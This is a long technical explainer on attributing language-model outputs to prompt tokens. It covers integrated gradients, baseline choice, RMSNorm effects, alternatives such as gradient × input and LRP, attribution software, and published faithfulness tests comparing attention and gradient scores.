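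Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the tokens. A method that gave the whole sum to the first token would be complete, as would one that added up gradients along a curved path. The argument for a straight path is symmetry, which requires two inputs to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values and equal baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always ensures this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness results still rest on assumptions, because each fixes the class of methods in advance.

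The choice of attribution method can change the scores considerably, even for a function as simple as min(a, b). With a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, a is the smaller number along the entire path, so IG assigns the full score of 1 to a and 0 to b. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics switches the inputs on one at a time, averages each input's effect over every order, and gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective. Setting b to zero would still cut the output from 1 to 0, so an IG score of zero does not mean that removing a word would leave the model's output unchanged.

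### Scoring a prompt

A researcher can apply IG to a language model as follows:

1. Split the prompt into tokens and look up their embeddings.
2. Choose a baseline embedding for each token, such as all zeros.
3. Make m blends of the two, with the k-th blend a fraction k/m of the way from the baseline to the prompt. All the tokens move together.
4. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient of the target score with respect to every embedding.
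5. Average the m gradients for each token.
6. Multiply each number in the average by the matching number in the token's embedding minus its baseline, and add up the products.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. If the average gradient for "superb" is (0.5, −1) and its embedding minus the baseline is (2, 0.5), its score is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. If the tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, researchers can add the tokens' scores to get the word's score. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) does this for "unmotivated", which was three tokens in their model.

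*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used this procedure to find which words led two Phi-3 models to label a text "Evaluation" rather than "Deployment". The target score was the difference between the logits of those two words at the last position, with a baseline of zeros and 50 steps. The researchers set the gradients of the instruction tokens to zero to keep only the scores of the text being labeled. As a result, the remaining scores no longer add up to the full difference in output between the input and the baseline. In a study of prompt wording, this step would also remove the scores of the instruction tokens that the study needs to compare.

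For longer answers, each generated token needs its own target score. Huang and Chan (2026) warn in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that noise can build up when researchers combine attributions over many generated tokens.

### Reading the signs

If the target score is the logit of "positive" minus that of "negative", a word with a positive attribution score pushed the model toward "positive", compared with the baseline. In the film review, "superb" might score about +1.6 and "thin" about −0.9. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives the size and sign of the scores their meaning.

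Taking the absolute value of a token's score loses the direction of its effect. If a new instruction moved the score of "thin" from −0.9 to +0.9, the absolute value would stay at 0.9 and hide the reversal. Absolute values also break completeness, because they don't add up to the change in output. A signed sum, however, can hide activity within a token, since contributions of +5 and −5 from two embedding dimensions cancel out. The length of the vector of contributions would reveal this activity, but like absolute values, it is never negative and breaks completeness.

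Aghababaei and colleagues made a different compromise in their study of how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. When they colored the words for human readers, they removed every score whose sign disagreed with the overall result. This makes the picture simpler, but in a review that the model classifies as "positive", it would remove the negative score for "thin".

### How an unchanged word gets a new score

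The simplest model of how words in a prompt affect each other is a product, f(a, b) = ab, where a comes from the instruction and b from the review. Attention works partly like this, because it multiplies a weight that can depend on the instruction by a value vector that can come from the review.

With a = 2, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, the path runs through the points (2t, 3t). The gradient with respect to a is b, which equals 3t on the path, so

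IG for a = 2 × ∫₀¹ 3t dt = 3, and IG for b = 3 × ∫₀¹ 2t dt = 3.

The scores add up to the output of 6. Gradient × input multiplies each input by the gradient at the real input only, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 to a and 3 × 2 = 6 to b. The total is 12, twice the output, because each factor gets credit for the entire product.

Now suppose a new instruction lowers a to 1 while b stays at 3. The output falls to 3 and IG gives each input 1.5. The score of b has halved even though b did not change. Rewording the instruction in a real prompt can likewise lower the score of "superb". This is not an error, because the word now has a smaller effect. In the example, dividing each score by the total would hide the drop, because a and b each have a share of one half before and after.

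A word's share of the total attribution can also change when its effect does not. If f(a, b) = a + b, lowering a from 2 to 1 leaves b's score at 3 but raises its share from 0.60 to 0.75. Raw scores and shares measure different things, so a change in either should be shown with the other.

### Choosing a baseline

IG attributes the change in output between a baseline and the input, so its scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline for the product is (1, 1) instead of zero, the scores for a = 2 and b = 3 are 2 and 3, no longer an even split. They add up to 5 because the output is 6 at the input and 1 at the baseline.

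Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and whose output is close to zero, so that the scores describe the input alone. A language model may have no such baseline. Suppose "positive" leads the other answer by 0.5 logits at the baseline but by only 0.2 on the real prompt. The scores then add up to −0.3 even though the model answers "positive", because the prompt as a whole made that answer less likely than the baseline did.

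For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They argued that training gives unimportant words short embeddings, so zero is the extreme case of an unimportant word, though they acknowledged that it matches no valid text. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reported no discernible pattern in IG attributions from a zero baseline, and the researchers suspected that zero does not suit word embeddings.

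A common alternative baseline is the mask token, which models such as BERT are trained to treat as a missing word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) prefers it to the padding token, which fills out short texts. The padding embedding isn't trained, so it could lie close to a real word's embedding by chance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask baseline for a model trained to fill in masked tokens at every position. It adds that ordinary left-to-right models have no such baseline, because they aren't trained to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information.

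Padding can have a meaning of its own. The tutorial for Captum, a software library for attribution, sets the padding token of a Llama 2 model to its end-of-text marker, so a padding baseline in that setup would repeat the signal that the text has ended. Researchers can also use the average of all embeddings as the baseline, but this represents a typical token rather than a missing one.

Experiments confirm that the baseline matters but do not agree on the best one. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained BERT classifiers so that a planted token decided the answer, then counted how often IG ranked that token first:

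| Baseline | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 29% | 59% |
| Mask | 71% | 99% |
| Padding | 79% | 28% |

Padding was the best baseline for short reviews and the worst for long ones. Enguehard also found that IG did much better with mask than with padding in three BERT-type models. But Aghababaei and colleagues found that mask did slightly but consistently worse than zero, padding and the average embedding in a RoBERTa model that measures agency. The other three were about equal. They chose zero, partly because that baseline usually brought the model's output closest to zero. None of these models generates text, so the results offer little guidance for chat models.

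A researcher can also keep some tokens unchanged in the baseline, which gives them a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with the start and end markers when they explained a translation model, and Aghababaei and colleagues did it with their model's special tokens. In a chat prompt, it seems sensible to hold the template markers fixed, since erasing them would also erase the signal that a user is asking for something. If the instruction were held fixed too, the scores would measure what the review adds once the instruction is in place.

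### Zero baselines and normalization

Zero baselines have another problem in current language models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries before it enters a layer. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced the method and showed that rescaling the input doesn't change the output. For example, (3, 4) and (0.03, 0.04) both become (0.85, 1.13), before any learned scaling.

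When the path starts at zero, the embeddings change only in length, and normalization removes most of that change before the first attention layer. The layer therefore receives almost the same input 1 percent of the way along the path as at the end. Nearly all the change in its input happens close to the baseline, in a stretch whose width depends on a small constant that normalization adds to prevent division by zero. Evenly spaced steps can skip this stretch.

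*LibraGrad* (2024) proves that, with a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, the IG scores computed through LayerNorm, a close relative of RMSNorm, shrink toward zero as the small constant in its denominator does. A whole language model does not lose all its scores, because the original embedding also continues down the residual stream. But part of the credit can disappear, so the scores no longer add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the prompt. A baseline that points in another direction, such as the average embedding, should reduce this problem, because the blends of baseline and prompt then change direction as well as length.

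Normalization may also explain an odd result from Bastings and colleagues. In all nine of their BERT tests, IG from a zero baseline and gradient × input found the planted tokens at the same rate, to two decimal places. If rescaling the embeddings does not affect the output, the gradients at every point on the path are multiples of the gradient at the end, so averaging them produces the same token ranking as gradient × input.

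In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the gradients along IG's path from the baseline to the prompt in a small Llama model. When the model predicted "liberal" for a person described in the prompt, the plain gradient credited "Columbia", while IG mainly credited the earliest tokens. Very close to the baseline, the gradients were large and fell roughly exponentially from the first token onward, which the researchers attributed to the attention sink. Halfway along the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

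The example shows that a zero baseline can let the behavior of a nearly blank prompt dominate the scores, but it doesn't establish their broader conclusion that IG performs poorly in language models. They used only 20 steps and scored each token by the length of its vector of contributions, not the signed sum, so contributions that would have cancelled out still counted. In their benchmark, IG was about as good as gradient × input on the Qwen models, though clearly worse on several others.

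### Steps, time and memory

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps, and too few steps give the wrong total. For the function min(x, 1) between 0 and 2, five evenly spaced steps give a score of 0.80 and 25 give 0.96, while the true value is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for their translation model. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and increasing m if the two don't match.

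Using more steps makes the total more accurate but does less to improve the ranking of words. In Enguehard's tests on BERT, increasing the steps from 50 to 250 cut the error in the total from 0.304 to 0.055 but hardly changed how the scores performed in deletion tests. Aghababaei and colleagues saw the same pattern and chose 300 steps, beyond which the total barely improved. Ranking words therefore requires fewer steps than comparing the size of scores between two prompts, where an error of 0.3 could be as large as the effect of the wording.

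Each IG step needs one forward and one backward pass through the model. Processing 50 blends one at a time therefore takes about 50 times as long as computing a single gradient, but needs little more memory. Processing all 50 together is faster, but the software must store 50 sets of intermediate results, whose size grows with the length of the prompt.

A model with seven billion parameters also takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Captum's tutorial loads its Llama 2 model in 4-bit form to save this space, though the scores then describe the compressed model. Computing gradients for the embeddings but not the parameters also saves resources. When Liu and colleagues did this on one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds.

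### Paths that stay closer to real text

The straight path from "superb" to the baseline passes through points that don't correspond to any word. The model wasn't trained on such points, so its gradients there may reveal little about how it processes real text. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) instead uses a path that stays closer to real words. The method picks one of the current word's nearest neighbors that lies roughly in the direction of the baseline. It adjusts that neighbor's embedding so that every number in it moves steadily toward the baseline, then repeats the search from there.

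On one set of film reviews, this reduced the average distance between the path and the nearest real word by about a third in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. The method keeps completeness in principle, but summing over a few large jumps between words only approximates the integral. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another way to choose a curved path near real words.

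Enguehard warned that even if each blend of baseline and word embedding lies near a real word, the blends together may form a sentence with a different meaning. Sequential IG therefore moves one word at a time from the mask token's embedding to the word's own and leaves the rest of the text intact. Ordinary IG with the mask token as its baseline also did better than Sanyal and Ren's method on most measures, so a poor baseline may do more harm than blends that match no word.

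Sequential IG does not satisfy completeness for the prompt as a whole. In the product example, moving a from 0 to 2 while b stays at 3 gives a a score of 6. Doing the same for b also gives 6, so the total is 12, as with gradient × input. In Enguehard's test on BERT, the sum of the scores differed from the change in output between the full text and a fully masked one by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for IG. Sequential IG is also slower because it needs a separate path for every word. On short tweets, Aghababaei and colleagues measured 4.66 seconds per text for sequential IG and 0.45 for IG.

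Researchers also apply IG to internal components, such as single neurons, but they use the name for several different formulas. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) warns that these versions do not necessarily satisfy the original axioms. The formulas can give different scores because a neuron may change only early on while the input moves evenly along its path. Suppose a neuron rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the output's gradient with respect to it is 2, and then stays at 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. Integrating the gradient over the neuron's actual change gives a score of 2. Some versions instead average the gradient over the input's path and multiply by the neuron's total change, which gives 1.

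### Cheaper scores

Gradient × input needs only one forward and one backward pass. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their attributions, uses it mainly for this reason. For each answer option, the method takes the dot product of a question token's embedding and the gradient of that option's log-probability with respect to that embedding. The result equals IG from a zero baseline when the output is a linear function of the embeddings. Otherwise, the method extends the slope at the real input to zero, so it has the saturation problem.

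The gradient norm, which is simpler still, is the length of the gradient vector for each token. It measures how strongly a small change to the embedding, in the most effective direction, could move the output. It needs no baseline, but it has no sign and its scores don't sum to a meaningful quantity. Some researchers instead take the mean of the gradient's entries, which lets positive and negative entries cancel. When Bastings and colleagues tested both on BERT, switching from the norm to the mean was enough to turn the most successful gradient score into one of the least successful. A related method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models, compared SmoothGrad with plain gradients and IG, and preferred IG.

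Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backward through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each operation so that the total stays the same. When two numbers are multiplied, a common rule gives each of them half of the product's score. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule breaks implementation invariance. The product 2 × 3 × 4 is 24. A network that computes (2 × 3) × 4 gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. IG with a baseline of zero gives each number 8 in both cases.

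This flaw matters less when comparing two prompts on the same model, because the arithmetic has the same structure for both. Versions of LRP also treat attention differently, which matters more for studying prompt wording. CP-LRP, for example, holds the attention weights fixed and passes credit only through the value vectors. If a new instruction changes the answer by redirecting attention to "thin", CP-LRP can show more credit flowing through "thin", but it gives the instruction no credit for causing the shift.

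For f(a, b) = ab, the methods give these scores to a and b:

| Method | a = 2, b = 3 (output 6) | a = 1, b = 3 (output 3) |
|---|---|---|
| IG from zero | 3 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Gradient × input | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| Gradient norm | 3 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| LRP with equal halves | 3 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

Here the gradient norm scores each input by the size of the other, so halving a does not change the score of a.

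### Software

Captum, one of two Python libraries that cover most of these methods, attaches IG to a model's embedding layer and returns one set of scores for each generated token and another for the whole answer. In its tutorial, the prompt describes Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, and the target is a list of his hobbies. IG ranked "lives" as the most important token, ahead of "lawyer" and the name of the town.

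Inseq specializes in models that generate text. Bau Lab's course notes list its methods, including IG, gradient × input, the discretized method of Sinha Roy and Kundu, and several based on attention or deletion. Their sample code sets "n_steps" to 5 and describes it as the number of tokens to generate. In Inseq, this setting controls the number of steps on the IG path, and 5 is well below the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary.

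## Tests of whether attention and gradient scores find the words a model uses

An attribution method can compute its scores correctly and still give the highest scores to words that hardly affected the model's answer. Researchers therefore test these methods against the model's behavior. Some tests change the prompt to see whether the answer depends on the highest-scoring words. In others, researchers insert the evidence into the prompt, so they know in advance which words the model needs to answer. The results conflict, and in one experiment the better method depended on the wording of the prompt.

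### Removing and keeping the top words

Comprehensiveness measures how far the target score falls when the researcher removes the highest-ranked words. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words remain. A good ranking produces a large fall in the first test and a small one in the second. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 for "The plot was thin but the acting was superb", and a method ranks "superb" and "acting" highest. If the probability drops to 0.45 without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.35. If it is 0.75 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.05.

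Both results depend on how many words the researcher removes. Deletion and insertion tests avoid this choice by going through the whole ranking. A deletion test removes words one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and records the target score after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the words back in the same order. With a good ranking, the score falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. The area under each curve summarizes how quickly the score changes.

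The same ranking can do well on one test and badly on another. If a review calls the acting both "superb" and "wonderful", either word may be enough for the model to predict "positive". A method that picks only "superb" then does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "wonderful" is still in the review after "superb" is removed.

### Why deleted text can mislead

Without "acting" and "superb", the review becomes "The plot was thin but the was". A model has seen little text like this in training, so its answer may change because the sentence is broken, whether or not it relied on the missing words. Huang and Chan note that a model may not use the same reasoning on such fragments as on the intact sentence. The problem is worse for sufficiency tests, which often discard four-fifths of the text.

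Replacing words instead of deleting them keeps the text at its normal length, but the result depends on the replacement. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared several options on GPT-2, an early language model, using 100 short film reviews. The test kept the top-ranked words and measured how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping random words. When the other words were deleted, attention succeeded 59.8 percent of the time and gradients 52.8 percent. Replacing them with a padding token, which GPT-2 never learned to treat as missing text, lowered the figures to 13.4 percent for attention and 21.6 percent for gradients, putting gradients ahead.

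Huang and Chan use a gentler test, which sets token embeddings to zero at random, with probabilities that depend on the attribution scores. In an older version, the probability of keeping each token equaled its score, so methods with higher average scores kept more of the text. On one set of film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and IG kept 18. Huang and Chan therefore raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. They repeat this for shares from 5 to 95 percent and take the area under the curve.

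They ran the test on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with three classification datasets and two that call for longer written answers. Higher is better in every row:

| Test and model | Attention | IG | Gradient × input | Plain gradient | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping top words, Llama | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.427 |
| Keeping top words, Mistral | 0.461 | 0.458 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
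| Removing top words, Llama | 0.768 | 0.864 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.779 |
| Removing top words, Mistral | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.493 | 0.490 | 0.499 |

All the methods beat random scores when the test kept the top words, but they barely differed from one another. When the test removed the top words, IG on Mistral did no better than chance. The gradient methods' lead on Llama came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores reached 2.2. On the other four datasets, attention averaged 0.567 and IG 0.542. Random scores beat every method in the removal test on Mistral with short film reviews. IG may also have done worse because it used only 16 steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommended.

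### Comparing a ranking with random words

Almost any deletion damages a prediction, so a large fall means little until one knows what removing random words would have done. Basu and Chakraborty made this comparison the center of their test. For a prediction score s, they compute the share of the original signal that survives when only the top fifth of the tokens remain:

share kept = (s(top words) − s(empty)) / (s(full text) − s(empty)).

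The empty input keeps the instruction but contains no review. In their example, a model gives "positive" a score of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and 0.50 for the empty input. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so these two words keep 0.22 / 0.28, or 0.79, of the full review's gain over the empty input. They then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of two words. If the method's words keep a larger share than 46 of these sets, its win rate is 92 percent. A method that picks words at random should have a win rate of about 50 percent.

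They also repeat each test with different filler, replacing the discarded words with words from other texts and leaving out any that give away the answer. In the example, this lowers the share kept to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 percent, even though the method chose the same two words.

The full experiment covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: classifying short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDb) and news topics (AG News), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention averaged over all layers and heads had a win rate of 86.4 percent when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words and 42.6 percent when they replaced them. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the win rates were 77.3 and 77.5 percent. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching between deletion and replacement moved attention's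 win rate across their 55 percent threshold for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts, but replacement did for most models on long reviews, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves very little normal text.

With deletion, 18 of 56 win rates were below 50 percent, and 14 of those 18 were for gradients. About half of the 18 were within five points of 50 and could be due to chance, so Basu and Chakraborty's description of these explanations as worse than random is too strong for that half. The failure is clear in four short reviews that they examined closely, where gradients in Llama 3.1 picked words such as "a" over adjectives such as "gorgeous" and lost to every random set.

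IG is missing from most of this evidence. Basu and Chakraborty left it out for models with seven billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory, and report IG results only for BERT. They describe those results as strong, but in their table IG did not beat random words by a statistically significant margin on any of the five datasets. It kept more of the signal than attention or gradients on short reviews (0.492, against 0.398 and 0.394) but the least of any method on long ones (0.149, against 0.385 and 0.519).

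### The better method depends on the wording

Basu and Chakraborty also ran GPT-2 with several wordings of each task's prompt. They label the wordings by type, such as "minimal" or "question". The table gives the model's accuracy and both methods' win rates in percent.

| Task | Wording | Accuracy | Attention | Gradient | Attention's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Standard | 52 | 72.7 | 62.0 | +10.7 |
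| SST-2 | Minimal | 59 | 43.4 | 55.2 | −11.8 |
| SST-2 | Question | 72 | 47.3 | 46.3 | +1.0 |
| SST-2 | Completion | 64 | 67.5 | 64.6 | +2.9 |
| SST-2 | Quoted | 74 | 60.3 | 50.3 | +10.0 |
| AG News | Standard | 47 | 71.1 | 48.8 | +22.3 |
| AG News | Minimal | 65 | 62.8 | 67.9 | −5.1 |
| AG News | Question | 73 | 58.9 | 47.3 | +11.6 |
| e-SNLI | Standard | 31 | 63.7 | 14.7 | +49.0 |
| e-SNLI | Verb | 31 | 95.5 | 24.0 | +71.5 |
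| e-SNLI | True, false or unknown | 34 | 65.9 | 68.6 | −2.7 |

On short film reviews, attention did better than gradients with the standard wording but worse with the minimal one, so the choice of method would depend on which wording was tested. With the question wording, neither method beat randomly chosen words. On long reviews, the methods were never more than 2.1 points apart, though both fell to about 34 percent when the prompt asked for a rating.

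If attention highlights "superb" under the standard wording and "the" under the minimal one, the model may have changed the words it relies on, or attention may have stopped tracking them. The drop in attention's win rate from 72.7 to 43.4 percent suggests the second explanation. Researchers comparing prompt variants therefore have to test the method under each wording separately. Even a high win rate under both would not show how stable the scores are.

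The table is limited evidence about current models because GPT-2 barely managed these tasks. Its accuracy on e-SNLI was no better than guessing among three answers, and a model that guesses may respond more to the format of the prompt than to the text. In Basu and Chakraborty's main experiment, attention scored 60.6 percent and gradients 56.0 percent with the same model and film reviews, but none of the five wordings produced that pair of figures. They give no margins of error for the prompt table, so some of the differences between wordings may be noise. However, the reversal on SST-2 is large, and gradients also scored higher than attention on AG News with the minimal wording.

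### Planting one example that settles the rule

Planted evidence avoids some of these problems because the prompt can stay intact. Bastings and colleagues planted evidence by training BERT to rely on a chosen token. With a language model, a researcher can instead plant it through in-context learning, in which the model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts in which all the examples but one fit two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling their number. Turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" fits only the rule of adding two letters, so this example shows which rule to apply to the final question. Ye and colleagues built five such tasks and a simpler one, in which the model looks up the value the prompt gives for a key.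 Each task had 360 questions.

The researchers fine-tuned six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on the tasks before testing them. They added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the example that determined the answer had the highest total, or one of the two highest. With ten examples, random guessing would pass the first check 10 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly.

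The gradient norm, the simplest gradient score, often beat both IG and attention weights. IG was the least accurate gradient method on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest that the blended inputs along IG's path may no longer represent the same task, since a half-erased set of examples need not imply any rule. On the smallest Gemma model, a padding baseline did worse than the zero baseline on every task.

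But the comparison used different target scores for different methods. For the gradient norm and gradient × input, the target was the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the answer under the other rule, while for IG it was the probability of the right answer alone. A word that makes both answers more likely, such as one that signals the expected format, can get credit under IG's target but little under the other. This mismatch may be part of the reason IG did worse.

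Removing whole examples generally worked best, but it still often missed the deciding example. On the smallest Gemma model, this method ranked the deciding example first for 92.2 percent of questions in the add-or-double task, but for only 50 to 56 percent in the other four tasks with an ambiguous rule. These misses occurred because the model had a default rule. In one task, without the deciding example, the model always answered correctly when the first rule was right and never when the second was. Each rule was right for half the questions, so removing the example didn't change the answer in the half where the first rule was right.

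This weakens the test as a measure of faithfulness. If the model would have given the same answer without the deciding example, a method that gives that example a low score may be correct. Ye and colleagues know that the example is needed to determine the rule, but not whether the model used it every time.

Datta, Wang and colleagues judged IG more favorably in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (2025). They found that its scores reliably capture how much individual examples influence a prediction, and that later examples generally score higher, in line with methods that use no gradients. Their work also indicates that IG works better with some prompt formats than with others.

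IG can broadly track the influence of examples and still fail to rank a particular one first, so these results are less contradictory than they look. Ye and colleagues placed the deciding example at a random position after the first, so a bias toward late examples would make IG miss it when it came early. In their key-and-value task, IG did better when that example came near the end.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which tested five models with up to seven billion parameters on passages of known origin, warns that such a preference may come from the model, the attribution method or both. In an example from *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), IG treated positions more evenly than the plain gradient did, but favored full stops over commas. Datta and colleagues report agreement with methods that use no gradients, which makes a real preference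 in the model more likely, unless those methods share the same bias.

### A password in a long text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), hid a sentence with a made-up password, "Yin", in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for it at the end. When the model answered correctly, they measured what share of the total attribution went to the system text, the password sentence and the question. They tested seven existing methods, including the gradient norm, gradient × input and attention rollout, but not IG.

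All seven methods gave most of the credit to irrelevant text. The table shows the percentage of credit that went to the relevant parts, and the percentage those parts would get if every token had an equal score. AT2, the strongest older method in most of these tests, fits a linear model to attention weights. ABO is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
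|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 |
| Gradient × input | 12.20 | 1.68 | 13.58 | 1.81 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 |
| ABO | 41.75 | 18.83 | 45.34 | 15.43 |

A third model, with 14 billion parameters, gave similar results. In one example, AT2 assigned much of the misplaced credit to common function words and punctuation.

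The share of the total score that falls on irrelevant text grows with the length of the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the errors grow too. Much of the increase occurs because the relevant parts stay the same size while the irrelevant text gets longer, so small scores on thousands of tokens add up. The figures for Mistral imply that AT2 scored the average relevant token 3.3 times as high as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and about 8 times as high at 10,000. For the gradient norm, the ratio went from about 1.5 to 1.6. On Llama 2, however, both gradient methods got worse by this measure, and gradient × input ended up scoring irrelevant tokens higher on average than relevant ones.

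This helps reconcile the password test with the findings of Ye and colleagues, who reported that gradient methods held up or improved on the smallest Gemma model when the number of examples rose from 10 to 100. They measured only which example ranked highest, and a method can rank the right words first while still giving most of its credit to other words.

A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and had models answer questions about the remaining text. With half the tokens deleted, Qwen3-14B answered 79.6 percent of questions correctly when they scored tokens by gradient norm, compared with 45.5 percent for the control with equal scores. With 95 percent deleted, accuracy fell to 10.1 percent for the gradient norm and 51.2 percent for ABO. Gradients seem good enough for finding text the model can do without,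 but poor for finding the few words that matter most.

ABO adds an adjustable number to each token's attention score, using the same number in every head and layer, and searches for the values that make the answer most probable. A penalty keeps most of these numbers small. This measures how much more probable the answer would become if the token got extra attention, which differs from how much the token contributed in the original run. The test also assumes that the unrelated text has no effect on the answer. A correct answer does not prove this, because irrelevant text can still change the probability of "Yin" by drawing attention away from the password.

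### Changing single words of an instruction

Researchers can also measure the importance of words without looking inside the model, so they can test even the strongest commercial models. In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) proposed the ZIP score for measuring the importance of each word in an instruction. They made versions of the instruction by replacing the word with synonyms and related words suggested by GPT-4, and by leaving it out. They discarded versions that changed the meaning too much or were ungrammatical, which left about nine per word. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the ZIP score is the percentage of answers to these versions that differ from the answer to the original instruction.

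The first test of the ZIP score used 20 instructions with an obvious key word, such as "Say the word green". With GPT-4o mini, the ZIP score ranked the key word first in 90 percent of cases. LIME, an older method that deletes random words and fits a linear model to the results, did so in 60 percent. But this is an easy test, because the key word is itself the required answer.

They then scored seven popular instructions on four models, with 150 questions per dataset. For "Let's think step-by-step" on GPT-4o mini, "step-by-step" was the most important word on two sets of math problems, with scores of 28.44 and 5.83. On a set of reasoning tasks, the most important word was "think", with a score of 3.80. A word's importance therefore depended on the questions that followed the instruction.

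The size of a ZIP score is hard to interpret because the models' answers could vary randomly even when the prompt did not change, and the score does not subtract this variation. On the harder math problems, the top three words of another instruction, "answer", "sure" and "right", scored 27.66, 27.61 and 26.44. Such similar scores suggest that much of each was ordinary variation on difficult questions. This may also explain why Gohari Sadr and colleagues found higher scores wherever the model was less accurate. They also ran a significance test against repeats of the unchanged instruction, which is a better guide to whether a word matters.

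A high score also doesn't mean a word helps. In a longer instruction that began "Take a deep breath", removing "step-by-step" made GPT-4o mini more accurate.

### Testing every combination of prompt parts

Changing one word at a time misses effects that depend on what else the prompt contains. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) instead tests every combination of a set of prompt parts placed before the question "3+2=". Each prompt opens with one of seven short texts or none, followed by any subset of ten worked examples (five correct, five wrong). This gives 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts.

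For each prompt, they divided the probability of "5" as the next token by its probability after "3+2=" alone. They then fitted a regression,

y = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ,

where y is that ratio, xᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if not, and βᵢ is the part's average effect. The individual parts explained 72 percent of the variation in Mistral-7B and 77 percent in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Some of the estimated effects were:

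| Part of the prompt | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | +0.045 | −3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | +0.069 | −2.929 |
| "To do addition, add the two numbers." | +0.176 | +0.130 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | +0.134 | +0.069 |
| "2+3=5" | +0.228 | +0.127 |
| "2+2=3" | −0.586 | −0.144 |

All five wrong examples lowered the probability of "5" in both models. The effects of the instructions were less predictable. Telling the models to subtract helped one of them nearly as much as telling it to add, and the other about half as much, so the benefit is very unlikely to have come from the meaning of the sentence. The expert role greatly lowered GPT-OSS's score, but perhaps only because it led the model to begin its reply with a word other than "5", which the score counts as a failure.

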